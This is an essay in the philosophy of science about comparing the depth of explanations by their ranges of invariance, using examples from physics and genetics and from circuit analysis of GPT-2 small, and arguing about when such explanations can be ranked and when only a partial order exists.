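# Comparing the depth of explanations that hold over different ranges of interventions

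## What a range of invariance is, and why ranges do not always nest

In the philosophy of science, explanatory depth is how good an explanation is. Newton's explanation of the tides, for example, seems deeper than saying that salt dissolved because somebody put it in water. One influential account of this difference comes from James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, and Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*. On their account, an explanation relies on a generalization, which states how an outcome depends on one or more variables. The explanation is deeper if that generalization would still hold under a wider range of changes.

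This account ranks two explanations easily when one generalization holds wherever the other does and in further cases too. But often each generalization holds under some changes that break the other, and then the account gives no ranking. The same difficulty arises in research on neural networks, where people explain a network's behaviour by pointing to a part of it and then test the explanation under conditions that differ from one study to the next.

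### Interventions and what-if questions

The working example in Hitchcock and Woodward is a plant. Suppose its height $Y$ depends on the water $X_1$ and the fertilizer $X_2$ that it receives:

$$Y = a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 + U$$

$a_1$ and $a_2$ are fixed numbers, and $U$ stands for unknown sources of error. The equation is not a law of nature. It may be false of other plants, and it is false of this one if somebody floods the pot. But it still explains the plant's height if, for some changes in water and fertilizer, the height would have changed by roughly the amount the equation gives. This is because we can then use it to answer what-if questions, meaning questions about how the outcome would have differed if a cited variable had been set differently. For example, if $a_1$ is two centimetres per litre, three more litres would have made the plant six centimetres taller.

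An intervention is a change that sets one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. Woodward gives four conditions for an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$. The intervention must be wholly responsible for the change in $X$, and the generalization under test must imply that this change makes a difference to $Y$. The intervention must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, and it must not be correlated with other causes of $Y$. A natural process that meets these conditions also counts as an intervention.

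A barometer shows why the conditions matter. Falling atmospheric pressure lowers the reading and also brings on storms, so the reading is a good guide to storms. But suppose someone sets the reading at random and fixes the dial there. This has no effect on whether storms occur. The reading does not explain the storms because the correlation between them breaks down when someone intervenes on the reading.

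A generalization is invariant under a change if it would continue to hold when the change occurs. Its range of invariance is the set of interventions and other changes under which it is invariant (Woodward uses the word "domain"). To explain anything at all, a generalization must hold under at least some interventions that alter the outcome if the generalization is right. Hitchcock and Woodward call these testing interventions.

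A generalization does not meet that minimum just by holding under changes in background conditions, meaning factors it does not mention, because every true statement holds under many such changes. One of Woodward's examples is the generalization that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. It would have stayed true wherever Mars had been, but putting a penny into the pocket would not have turned the penny into a dime.

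Yet once an explanation has met the minimum, stability under background changes does seem to make it better. Hitchcock and Woodward resolve this apparent tension by tracing sensitivity to background conditions to missing variables. Galileo's law of free fall relates the height of a drop to the time it takes, and it fails on Mars because it leaves out the planet's mass and radius. Newton's laws include both. So a change in the planet's mass is a change in background conditions for Galileo's law but an intervention on a cited variable for Newton's.

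A range is more than a list of values, because whether an equation holds can also depend on how a variable is set. The plant equation holds when $X_1$, the amount of water, is set by watering the plant every week, but it fails when the plant gets the same total on the last day of the season, because the plant will not shoot up. A high-pressure hose that damages the plant is a slightly different case. It affects height by a route other than the amount of water, so arguably using it is not an intervention on $X_1$. Hitchcock and Woodward think it matters little where we draw that line. Either way, the equation is less widely usable than the values of $X_1$ alone would suggest.

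Holding for just any scattered set of values is also not enough to make a generalization explanatory. They construct a doctored version of Galileo's law that gives the right fall times for a handful of heights and the wrong ones everywhere in between, and they compare it to a broken watch, which is right twice a day. Their natural fix is to require that an explanatory generalization hold under all testing interventions in some neighbourhood of the actual values. If the object fell from 20 metres, the law has to work for heights slightly above and below 20 metres.

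### Wider ranges and deeper explanations

A generalization correctly predicts what would happen under every testing intervention within its range, so one with a wider range can be used to answer more what-if questions and therefore explains more deeply. A theory of the physiology of plant growth would presumably still hold where a plant's height no longer follows the straight-line equation, so it would explain that plant's height more deeply than the equation does.

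*Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a later Brains Blog post setting out the same approach, gives a practical reason to value a wider range of invariance. Relations that hold under more changes are easier to carry over to new situations and offer more scope for manipulation and control. This seems right, but while it is a reason to prefer more range to less, it doesn't explain how to weigh invariance under some changes against invariance under others.

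The width of a range is also different from scope, the number of systems to which a generalization applies. Joining Galileo's law to Boyle's law, which relates the pressure and volume of a gas, produces a statement that applies to more systems than either law alone. But someone who wants to know what the pressure of a particular gas depends on learns nothing from the half about falling bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* uses this case to separate depth from scope. Comparing depth therefore means comparing how much two explanations of the same outcome reveal about what that outcome depends on.

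A rough formula fitted to data may be more accurate within its narrow range than the deeper theory is. Hitchcock and Woodward say that depth has more than one dimension, but they also allow that accuracy might be a separate virtue. It is simplest to treat accuracy as separate and use "depth" only for width of range.

Woodward takes a clear example of one range inside another from Trygve Haavelmo, a founder of econometrics. A series of speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road would yield an accurate relation between the pressure on the gas pedal and the car's top speed, which a driver could use to hold a chosen speed. The relation would break down on a hill, in a headwind, with a different fuel mixture or clean spark plugs, or if the driver pressed the pedal hard enough to break it. The laws of thermodynamics and the engineering principles behind the engine would still hold in all these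 cases. Woodward argues that, to a very good approximation, any change that disrupts those laws and principles also disrupts the pedal relation, while many changes disrupt the pedal relation alone. Its range is therefore a proper subset of theirs (contained in it, but smaller). The pedal relation still explains the car's speed within its range, though the explanation is shallow.

The other pair is about gases. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of $n$ moles of gas, with $R$ a constant. The van der Waals equation, written here for one mole, adds two corrections:

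$$\left(P + \frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V - b) = RT$$

The constant $a$ reflects the attraction between molecules and $b$ reflects their size. In a thin gas $V$ is large, so $a/V^2$ and $b$ hardly matter and the equation reduces to $PV = RT$, the ideal gas law for one mole. When the gas is compressed until its molecules fill a noticeable share of the space and attract each other appreciably, the ideal gas law breaks down. The van der Waals equation still holds in at least some of these conditions, and it also helps explain phase transitions, such as a gas turning into a liquid. Here again one range lies wholly inside the other, with the ideal gas law having the narrower range.

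Two ranges are nested when one contains the other, as in both of these examples. Both follow the proper-subset test, under which the deeper of two explanations of the same outcome is the one whose range properly contains the other's. The test is appealing because it requires no judgment about how much any particular intervention matters. We don't have to decide whether hills matter more than headwinds, because the engineering principles hold under both.

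### Pairs that the test leaves unranked

Woodward is open about how far this goes. The test, he writes, "obviously yields only a partial ordering", since for many pairs of generalizations neither range is a proper subset of the other. Where the test does apply, it supports ordinal comparisons only. It places the van der Waals equation above the ideal gas law without indicating how far above, and it gives no grounds for calling either range large in any absolute sense. (Haavelmo had wanted a "size" for such sets, without explaining how to find it, and Woodward himself looked to changes that have a privileged status within a given science.)

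A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked without calling them equal. Containment among sets is the standard example. Every set contains itself, two sets that contain each other are the same set, and if A contains B and B contains C, then A contains C. But for some pairs of sets, neither contains the other. Similarly, in a family tree, a woman is an ancestor of her granddaughter, but two cousins are not ancestors of each other.

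A comparison of two explanations has four possible results: the first is deeper, the second is deeper, they are equally deep, or they are incomparable, meaning that neither is deeper and they are not equally deep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the same relation between goods, where neither is better but they are not equally good. By the proper-subset test alone, two explanations are equally deep only if their generalizations have exactly the same range, so "neither is deeper" does not imply a tie.

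For example, suppose an outcome depends on a variable $x$ that runs from 0 to 10. One generalization, G1, holds under interventions that set $x$ anywhere from 0 to 4. Another, G2, holds under interventions that set $x$ anywhere from 3 to 8. If the actual value of $x$ is 3.5, it is inside both ranges, so both generalizations explain the actual outcome.

G1 correctly predicts what would have happened if $x$ had been 1, and G2 does not. For $x = 6$, G2 is right and G1 is wrong, and for $x = 9$ both fail. Since each range includes a value that the other lacks, neither contains the other, and G1 and G2 are incomparable by the proper-subset test. The range of G2 is longer, five units against four, but the test does not take length into account. A generalization that held only from 1 to 4 would rank below G1, but it too would be incomparable with G2.

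Hitchcock and Woodward's list of ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another includes cases where their ranges are "partially or totally disjoint". They describe the comparison in these cases as somewhat more complicated.

### Circuits and their ranges

Explanations of neural networks can be related in the same way as G1 and G2. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. It usually explains a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a part of the network said to carry out that behaviour. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the paper's task and model as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

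In the indirect object identification task, a model should complete the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small by comparing the logits of the two names, which are the model's scores before it converts them into probabilities. Across 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

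Their circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Roughly, the heads work in three stages:

- Some heads detect that a name, here "John", has occurred before.
- Others use this to steer the last group of heads away from the repeated name.
- The last group attends to the name that remains, "Mary", and copies it to the output.

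The other heads in the circuit play supporting roles, and a few of them actually push against the right answer.

To find and test the circuit, Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. These prompts make up their prompt distribution, meaning the inputs, and their frequencies, on which researchers find or test a circuit. The choice of distribution can affect which circuit they find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes the common procedure, in which researchers score the causal importance of a network's parts, combine the scores over a dataset meant to represent the behaviour, and keep the parts that matter most.

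The test uses ablation, which means replacing the activity of chosen network parts with zeros, averages or activity from another input. Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside the circuit to see whether the circuit could do the task without them. They used averages rather than zeros, because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may depend on the usual level of activity. They took the averages over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example in which Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys the flowers. Averaging over such sentences removes the information about which name occurred twice but keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

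Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone, with the rest of the network ablated, reproduces the whole network's behaviour. Here the correct name's average lead fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

The terms used for the plant and the car apply fairly easily here. The claim about the circuit is a generalization about how the model's output depends, through these heads, on the names in the prompt. Swapping "Mary" for "Alice" is an intervention on a variable that the claim cites. Moving to a new sentence template is more like a change in background conditions. Ablating a head is an intervention inside the network. A circuit's range of invariance would then be the set of combinations of prompts and interventions under which the claim about it holds. It has to be combinations because Miller and colleagues argue that prompts and ablation together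 determine what a circuit has to do. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes part of this in its account of the field, treating a mechanistic explanation as always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

The conditions that researchers have tested are only a sample of that range. Wang and colleagues also tried prompts in which both names occur twice, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day." The correct name's lead dropped to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. These prompts may still be within the circuit's range, since the account of the circuit suggested trying them and a correct account of a mechanism should also cover its errors. But on these prompts the heads that do the steering also attend to the second "Mary". The original analysis did not cover this pattern and left open whether the account holds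 there.

They did find a limit on the range of interventions. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both in the same way. It did when they removed heads at random or a whole functional group at a time. But when they searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the two differ most, they found some that produced a difference of as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original lead.

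Suppose there are two circuit accounts of this behaviour. The first holds on the original templates under mean ablation but fails when both names are repeated. The second holds on the prompts with repeated names when the ablated heads are given activity from another input, but does poorly on some of the original templates. Each gives correct answers in some cases where the other is wrong, so neither range is a proper subset of the other, and the proper-subset test cannot rank them, just as it cannot rank G1 and G2.

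## The view that some explanations cannot be ranked by depth

On this view, depth only partially orders explanations. Containment settles some comparisons, but when neither of two ranges of interventions contains the other, no further fact makes one explanation deeper. The best argument for this view is a short mathematical result about what is needed to compare ranges by size.

### Containment and agreement among measures

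A measure assigns each set of interventions a size, and never makes a set smaller than a set it contains. Length is a measure for ranges such as 0 to 4. If there are finitely many interventions, counting them is also a measure, whether or not some are given more weight than others. One range contains another exactly when every measure makes the first at least as large as the second.

To prove it, call the ranges $A$ and $B$. If $A$ contains $B$, no measure makes $A$ smaller, because the definition of a measure forbids it. For the other direction, suppose that $A$ does not contain $B$. Then some intervention $i$ lies in $B$ but not in $A$. Put all the weight on it, so that the size of any set $S$ is

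$$m_i(S) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } i \text{ is in } S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This rule is a measure because any set that contains a set including $i$ also includes $i$. It gives $B$ a size of 1 and $A$ a size of 0. So whenever $A$ does not contain $B$, at least one measure makes $A$ smaller than $B$. Therefore, if every measure makes $A$ at least as large as $B$, $A$ must contain $B$.

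Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, relied on the first half of this. He was comparing two systems of equations that fit the same data equally well. In the system that describes the real causal structure, each coefficient belongs to a separate causal link, so an intervention can change one coefficient and leave the others alone. The other system's coefficients are mixtures of these, and changing a single link disturbs several of them at once. The second system therefore has the narrower range, and Woodward concludes that "any properly behaved measure" will agree. (Strictly, a measure that gives no weight to the extra interventions would produce a tie, so a properly behaved measure has to give them some.)

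The second half of the result applies to pairs like G1, which holds when $x$ is from 0 to 4, and G2, which holds when $x$ is from 3 to 8. A measure with all its weight on $x = 1$ makes the range of G1 larger, and one with all its weight on $x = 6$ makes the range of G2 larger. Two explanations are incomparable in depth when measures disagree in this way, which happens whenever neither range contains the other. If one range does contain the other, no measure makes the contained range larger. Two explanations are equally deep only if their ranges are identical, since only identical ranges get the same size from every measure.

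Excluding measures that put all the weight on one intervention doesn't remove the disagreement, though such measures may seem like cheating because more than one amount of water matters to a plant. Two measures can give some weight to every part of the scale and still rank G1 and G2 differently. If a measure puts 90% of its weight between 0 and 3 and spreads the other 10% over the rest of the scale, G1 gets at least 90% and G2 at most 10%. If it puts the 90% between 4 and 8 instead, the result is reversed.

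Anyone who ranks G1 and G2 by the size of their ranges has excluded some measures, and containment gives no reason to exclude them. Some measures may still be better than others for another reason. If not, explanations can be ranked by depth only where the partial order ranks them.

### Why unranked pairs are not ties

Two explanations may not be equally deep even if neither is deeper. Philosophers who study the comparison of values test whether two options are equally good by imagining a slight improvement to one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Joseph Raz, of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So the two careers are not equally good. Ruth Chang named this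 the small improvement argument, but R. Duncan Luce had already published a version about preferences in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa.

The test is easy to apply to ranges. Suppose we extend G1 to hold from 0 to 4.1. The extended version is deeper than G1 because its range contains all of G1's and a little more. If G1 and G2 were equally deep, the extended version would therefore be deeper than G2. But it still fails at $x = 6$, where G2 holds, so it remains incomparable with G2. Raz's example relies on our intuitions about careers, whereas here each step follows from the ranges.

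The improvement can also be large. G1 could be widened until it held from 0 to 7.9, and it would still be incomparable with G2, because only G2 holds between 7.9 and 8. This is the least attractive consequence of the view, since most people would presumably say that a generalization holding from 0 to 7.9 is deeper than one holding from 3 to 8.

One reply to the small improvement argument appeals to vagueness. It may be indeterminate which of two careers is better, just as it may be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument gives no way to distinguish this indeterminacy from real incomparability. Ranges usually have vague edges, because a generalization that holds approximately does not stop holding at an exact point. But vagueness at the edges makes little difference to G1 and G2, because even if we blur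 every edge by half a unit, G1 clearly holds at 1 and G2 clearly doesn't, and the reverse is true at 6.

The word "deeper" could also be vague, with each measure being one way of making it precise. The claim that G1 is deeper than G2 would then be indeterminate rather than false, since it is true on some measures and false on others. The containment result is compatible with both this reading and real incomparability, so it can't decide between them, and on either one there is no answer to which of the two is deeper.

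Chang herself thinks that hard cases often involve two things being "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equal. Her argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, using an imagined series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo. Each is slightly less creative than the one before, and the last is clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot turn comparability into incomparability between such different artists, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

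This principle does not hold for containment. A generalization that holds from 3 to 4 ranks below G2, but if we extend its range down to 2.99, the two can no longer be ranked by containment. This could mean that depth is unlike creativity, or that containment is too strict a test of depth. The example with 7.9 gives some support to the second.

A more radical reply is that incomparability is impossible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers treat it as a matter of logic that, for any comparative, one of any two things is at least as $F$ as the other. If this is right about "deep", the ordinary word "deeper" cannot refer to containment. A defender of the partial order could still use "deeper" as a technical term for what containment ranks, but would then have to explain how that term relates to the ordinary word.

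### Preferences when ranges partly overlap

Hitchcock and Woodward consider more than containment when they compare depth. They point out that an explanation can be more invariant in different ways, such as by making background conditions explicit, and that these ways can conflict because depth "is not one-dimensional". In economics, for example, they contrast the older institutional approach, which often describes particular firms and markets accurately but explains little, with modern industrial organization theory, which explains more but omits many of those particulars.

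For ranges that are partly or totally disjoint, they suggest two grounds for preferring one generalization to another, provided the actual value lies in both ranges. It may be reasonable to prefer the generalization that is more accurate where the ranges overlap, or the one whose range the actual value falls "more squarely within". In their example, a generalization that holds whether we raise or lower $X$ may be preferable to one that holds only when we lower it.

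Suppose that $x$ is actually 3.8. The nearest edge of G1's range is at 4, only 0.2 away, while the nearest edge of G2's range is at 3, which is 0.8 away. This seems a sensible reason to prefer G2 if we want to know what would happen under small changes in either direction, since raising $x$ by just 0.3 would take it outside G1's range.

But the ranking depends on the starting value of $x$. If $x$ is 3.2, the distances are reversed and G1 ranks higher. If $x$ is 3.5, both edges are 0.5 away and the two generalizations tie. The test can therefore rank the same two generalizations in opposite orders for two plants of the same species. That is acceptable for comparing explanations of one particular outcome, but it doesn't give us an order of depth among generalizations.

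The local test also cannot be applied when the ranges do not overlap, since the actual value can then lie in at most one of them. It is harder to apply when there are several variables. Suppose one equation for a plant's height would survive a large change in water but only a small change in fertilizer, and another would survive the reverse. To find which has the nearer edge, we would have to decide how many grams of fertilizer count as much as a litre of water. So although the test spares us from weighing distant interventions against one another, we still have to weigh nearby ones.

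Accuracy in the overlap, where both generalizations hold, is no more helpful, because the incomparability comes from the cases where only one holds. If accuracy is a separate virtue from depth, preferring the more accurate generalization isn't ranking by depth. Hitchcock and Woodward present both suggestions only as preferences that may be reasonable.

Their rule against scattered ranges, that an explanatory generalization must hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, does more, because it removes some pairs from the comparison altogether. Galileo's law of free fall is $h = at^2$, where $a$ is about 4.9 if the height $h$ is in metres and the time $t$ in seconds. Their altered version is

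$$h + (h-h_0)(h-h_1)\cdots(h-h_n) = at^2$$

At each of the listed heights $h_0, h_1, \ldots, h_n$, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the altered law reduces to Galileo's. At every other height the product is not zero, and the altered law gives the wrong result. With two listed heights, 20 and 40 metres, it correctly gives about 2.0 seconds for a fall from 20 metres. For 21 metres it gives about 0.6 seconds, when the right answer is about 2.1. For 30 metres it makes $t^2$ negative, so it gives no landing time at all.

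Containment already places this altered law below Galileo's, but it cannot rank the law against a table of fall times that is reliable only for drops of 15 to 25 metres. Only the table holds at 18 metres and only the altered law at 40, so neither range contains the other. Containment alone therefore makes the two incomparable, which is absurd. The neighbourhood rule avoids this result. The altered law fails just above and below the actual height, so under this rule it explains nothing and does not need to be ranked.

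The partial-order view can adopt this rule without giving anything up, since the rule concerns which generalizations explain at all. The rule excludes neither G1 nor G2, because at $x = 3.8$ both hold throughout a neighbourhood of the actual value, and the rule sets no minimum size for the neighbourhood.

### Other standards of depth

Perhaps the problem comes from comparing ranges of invariance, and a different standard would rank every pair. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, proposes ranking explanations by abstraction, the degree to which a whole explanation applies to a range of possible situations. He objects that the range account always favours fundamental physics, because the fundamental laws hold under any physically possible change, whereas he thinks other sciences sometimes explain more deeply.

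His main example, from Woodward, is a gas that expands into a larger volume and settles at a new pressure. One explanation follows the position and momentum of each of the gas's about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules. The other uses the ideal gas law. The second is more abstract because it applies to a great many starting arrangements of the molecules, while the first applies to only one of them.

Weslake argues that the ideal gas law covers more possible systems than a list of every arrangement of molecules that would produce the same pressure. The law would hold whether the molecules obeyed Newtonian or quantum mechanics, but the list would cover only one of these cases. This is why he counts all logically possible systems, not just the physically possible ones.

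Weslake needs only a partial ordering of explanations by abstraction to show that explanations outside fundamental physics can be deeper in at least one respect. It is enough that the ideal gas explanation applies wherever the molecular one does and in other cases too. He does not claim that abstraction has a measure. An explanation typically applies to infinitely many possible systems, and he credits a referee with the point that the difficulty is in justifying a measure, not in defining one. Lewis and Belanger offer a measure-theoretic account of a closely related notion in *The generality of scientific models*.

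This is the proper-subset test again, applied to possible systems instead of interventions, so it also leaves some pairs of explanations unranked. Weslake discusses one such pair, taken from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. A genetic explanation of how a trait evolved leaves out the organism's observable characteristics, and an explanation in terms of those characteristics leaves out the genes, so neither is more abstract than the other.

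Counting abstraction as well as invariance toward depth also creates new unranked pairs. The ideal gas explanation is more abstract than the molecular explanation but less invariant. Weslake says that the two virtues trade off and that different sciences weigh them differently. Unless one of these weightings is correct, the two explanations have no overall ranking, although the range account did rank them.

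Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, is more critical of leaving pairs unranked. His case is Kepler's law of areas, according to which a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. One explanation uses the planet's angular momentum about the sun, $L$, which for a planet of mass $m$ is

$$L = 2m \times \text{(area swept per unit of time)}$$

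By a general theorem of Newtonian mechanics, $L$ changes at a rate equal to the torque, or turning force, on the planet. Gravity pulls the planet straight toward the sun, so it exerts no torque. $L$ therefore stays constant, and the planet sweeps out area at a constant rate.

The other explanation uses Newton's geometry. Suppose the sun is at $O$ and the planet moves from $P$ to $Q$ in one unit of time. Without any force, it would move the same distance in the same direction in the next unit, to a point $r$. The triangles $OPQ$ and $OQr$ have equal areas, because their bases $PQ$ and $Qr$ are equal and lie on one line, and they share the corner $O$. The sun's pull at $Q$ shifts the planet's destination from $r$ to a point $R$, in a direction parallel to $QO$. Triangles $OQr$ and $OQR$ share the side $OQ$ and have the same height above it, so their areas are also equal, however strong the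 pull is.

The first explanation tells us how the swept area would change if a force pushed the planet sideways or if there were more bodies. The second does not, because it leaves out how much a force changes a planet's motion. But it does show that the law of areas would survive if forces changed momentum by some amount other than the one in Newton's second law, as long as the change was still along the line of the force. The first explanation doesn't show this, because it assumes the whole of the second law. (Changing a law of nature is a stretch as an intervention, but a range of invariance includes other changes too.)

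The two ranges overlap and neither contains the other, so Woodward's test does not rank the two explanations. Imbert finds this unsatisfactory. He thinks the second explanation is better because the first contains information irrelevant to why the areas are equal. He suggests that an explanation is deeper if its premises are true, and hence the outcome would still occur, in a wider set of circumstances. He recognises that this criterion is not enough on its own, because it would make the best explanation of a fact the fact itself.

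Imbert's proposal ranks his own pair of explanations, because the premises of the second are a weakened version of the first's, so they are true wherever the first's are and in further circumstances. This ranking again depends on one set of circumstances containing the other. If each of two explanations drops a premise that the other needs, neither set contains the other, and we would need some way to compare their sizes. Imbert accepts that his criterion probably yields only a partial order.

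He also observes that this standard conflicts with Woodward's. An explanation needs more physical information to answer more questions about how an outcome would change, but less to cover more circumstances in which the outcome would stay the same. His example therefore shows that two explanations can be incomparable by one standard and ranked by another. Someone who accepts both standards faces the same kind of conflict as Weslake does between abstraction and invariance.

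The best-known account of depth as abstraction comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens. In *Depth*, he holds that a good causal explanation leaves out every detail that made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one causal model is an abstraction of another if every causal influence described in the first is also described in the second, and the second entails every statement in the first.

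Entailment also gives a partial order. Suppose a two-kilogram stone broke a window at 12 metres per second, and any stone of more than one kilogram would have broken it at any speed above 10. We could give the exact speed and say only that the stone weighed more than a kilogram, or give the exact weight and say only that it was moving faster than 10 metres per second. Both are abstractions of the full description, but neither entails the other. Here we can prefer a more abstract model that leaves out both exact figures and still entails the breakage, but this doesn't rank the first two.

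Strevens also describes generality as the breadth of the space of possible systems that a model fits, which sounds like a size. He needs to balance generality against accuracy and against cohesion, which is roughly how similar the underlying causal processes are across the systems the model fits. The reviewers complain that he gives "hints of measures, but no measures", and without measures it is unclear how to strike the balance.

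### Rankings that scientists make anyway

The main objection to stopping at a partial order is that scientists rank explanations that it leaves unranked. Weslake mentions the chemist Roald Hoffmann's claim that general, less accurate qualitative models help us to understand chemistry in a way that precise computation does not. If working scientists compare such models and often agree on how to rank them, it seems odd for a philosopher to tell them that the models cannot be ranked by depth.

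A defender of this view can reply that people who rank such explanations may be ranking them by something other than depth, such as accuracy, convenience or usefulness for a particular job. Imbert gives two cases in which people prefer different types of explanation because they want to do different things. Someone who wants to control a car's path in many conditions will want a single relation that covers them all, even if it includes details that are irrelevant to any one journey. Someone who hopes to see the green flash, a spot of green light that sometimes appears above the sun at sunset, will want to know all the circumstances that leave the effect intact. Weslake similarly allows that there may be pragmatic reasons for valuing one range of interventions over another.

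Rankings of depth are also hard to infer from what scientists do. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall, and ecologists apply them to very different animals. On Strevens's account, explanations that use them are not very deep by themselves, because the underlying physical processes have so little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Potochnik's objection that this doesn't match the judgments or practices of the scientists, who seem happy to use the equations. But scientists can be happy to use an equation without thinking that it explains deeply. The driver in Haavelmo's example can use the relation between the gas pedal and the car's speed while knowing that it is shallow.

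So the reply works well where preferences change with the task and the ranges stay the same. It is less convincing as an answer to every ranking that goes beyond containment, because then no scientist's judgment could count against the view. The generalization that holds from 0 to 7.9 is a hard case. A defender can point out that someone who works only with values between 7.9 and 8 would prefer G2, but it is not obvious why that person's needs should stop everyone else from calling the other generalization deeper. Still, anyone who calls it deeper because of its range would have to explain why measures that put most of their weight between 7.9 and 8 don't count.

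## The view that two partial accounts call for a wider one

On this view, if two generalizations each hold where the other fails, that is a sign that both leave out a variable. Perhaps we should look for that variable instead of asking which generalization is deeper. Once we find it, we can replace both generalizations with a third whose range contains theirs, and the proper-subset test then ranks the third as deeper than either.

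### Turning background conditions into variables

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways one generalization can be more invariant than another. In the last, the more invariant generalization includes as variables what the other treats as background conditions. They think this may be the most fundamental way.

Suppose that physicists on Earth and on Mars each measure how long objects take to fall. On Earth they find $h = 4.9t^2$ and on Mars about $h = 1.9t^2$, so a fall from 20 metres takes 2.0 seconds on Earth and 3.3 on Mars. Each law fails on the other planet, and neither range contains the other. For drops that are short compared with a planet's radius, Newton's laws entail

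$$h = \frac{GM}{2R^2}\,t^2$$

where $M$ and $R$ are the planet's mass and radius and $G$ is the gravitational constant. Earth's mass and radius give 4.9 and those of Mars give 1.9. The equation also works for planets that nobody has visited, and for an Earth of the same size with half the mass, where the number would be 2.45. Newton's laws cover long drops too, although these need a different equation because gravity weakens with distance.

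Their other example is the Hardy–Weinberg law in genetics. If a gene has two variants with frequencies $p$ and $q$, the law gives the frequencies of the three possible pairs in the next generation as $p^2$, $2pq$ and $q^2$. It holds only if mating is random, nobody migrates, no genes mutate and neither variant helps its carriers survive or reproduce. Population geneticists have more complex equations that include such factors. Suppose one equation allows for differences in survival but not migration, and another allows for migration but not differences in survival. Each holds in populations where the other fails. An equation with both factors as variables covers both ranges, and each narrower equation fails because of the factor it omits.

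But sometimes what is missing is the right function, and no new variable is needed. Physicists have two simple formulas for how brightly a hot body glows at a frequency $\nu$ when its temperature is $T$. Let $r = c\nu/T$, where $c$ is a constant. Brightness is proportional to $\nu^3e^{-r}$ according to Wien's formula and to $\nu^3/r$ according to the Rayleigh–Jeans formula. At any given frequency, Wien's formula works when the body is cool enough for $r$ to be large, and the Rayleigh–Jeans formula works when it is hot enough for $r$ to be small. Planck's formula covers both cases:

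$$\frac{\nu^3}{e^r - 1}$$

Planck's formula contains the term $e^r - 1$. When $r$ is large, this is close to $e^r$, as in Wien's formula, and when $r$ is small, it is close to $r$, as in the Rayleigh–Jeans formula. At $r = 10$ the Rayleigh–Jeans formula is too high by a factor of about 2,200, and at $r = 0.1$ Wien's is too low by a factor of about 10. Planck's formula has the same variables as the other two, frequency and temperature. So when neither account's range contains the other's, something may be missing, but it need not be a variable.

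### The patched generalization

A much easier way to get a wider range is to patch the two generalizations together. G1 holds when $x$ is from 0 to 4 and G2 when it is from 3 to 8, so the rule "use G1 if $x$ is 3.5 or less, and G2 if it is more" holds from 0 to 8. The proper-subset test ranks this patch above both G1 and G2, yet someone who already knew the two generalizations and where each holds would learn nothing from it. We can write a patch like this for any pair whose ranges we know, so if patches are good enough, finding a wider account is no achievement.

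Hitchcock and Woodward reject a similar trick, joining Galileo's law to a gas law, because the result adds nothing about what the time of a fall depends on. They use the case to answer an old puzzle for the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who held that explaining something means deducing it from laws. We can deduce Galileo's law from Newton's laws or from the statement "Galileo's law and the gas law", but only the first deduction explains it. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that if Earth's mass or radius changed, Galileo's law would be false, and we could use Newton's laws to work out what would replace it. No intervention on a variable in the conjoined law would make Galileo's law false, so the conjoined law does not show what the truth of Galileo's law depends on.

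Weslake discusses a version in which the law is "either Newton's laws or the ideal gas law". This law applies to both planets and gases, so it looks more abstract than either part alone. He replies that it contains redundant information wherever we use it, since the gas law doesn't help explain where the planets are. Abstraction therefore makes an explanation deeper only if nothing in the explanation is redundant.

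Neither reply clearly covers the patch, because both of its halves concern the same outcome. If $x$ is actually 2, the G2 half correctly predicts what would have happened at $x = 6$, where G1 fails, so the patch adds information about what the outcome depends on. If the G2 half is redundant because we don't need it to derive the actual outcome, then most of Galileo's law is redundant too, since we never use what it implies about 40 metres to explain a fall from 20 metres. On the range account, the law is deep because of those further implications.

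We also can't reject a patch for being written in two pieces, because the same function may have a single formula. For example, the function that equals $x$ when $x \geq 0$ and $-x$ when $x < 0$ is the same as $\sqrt{x^2}$.

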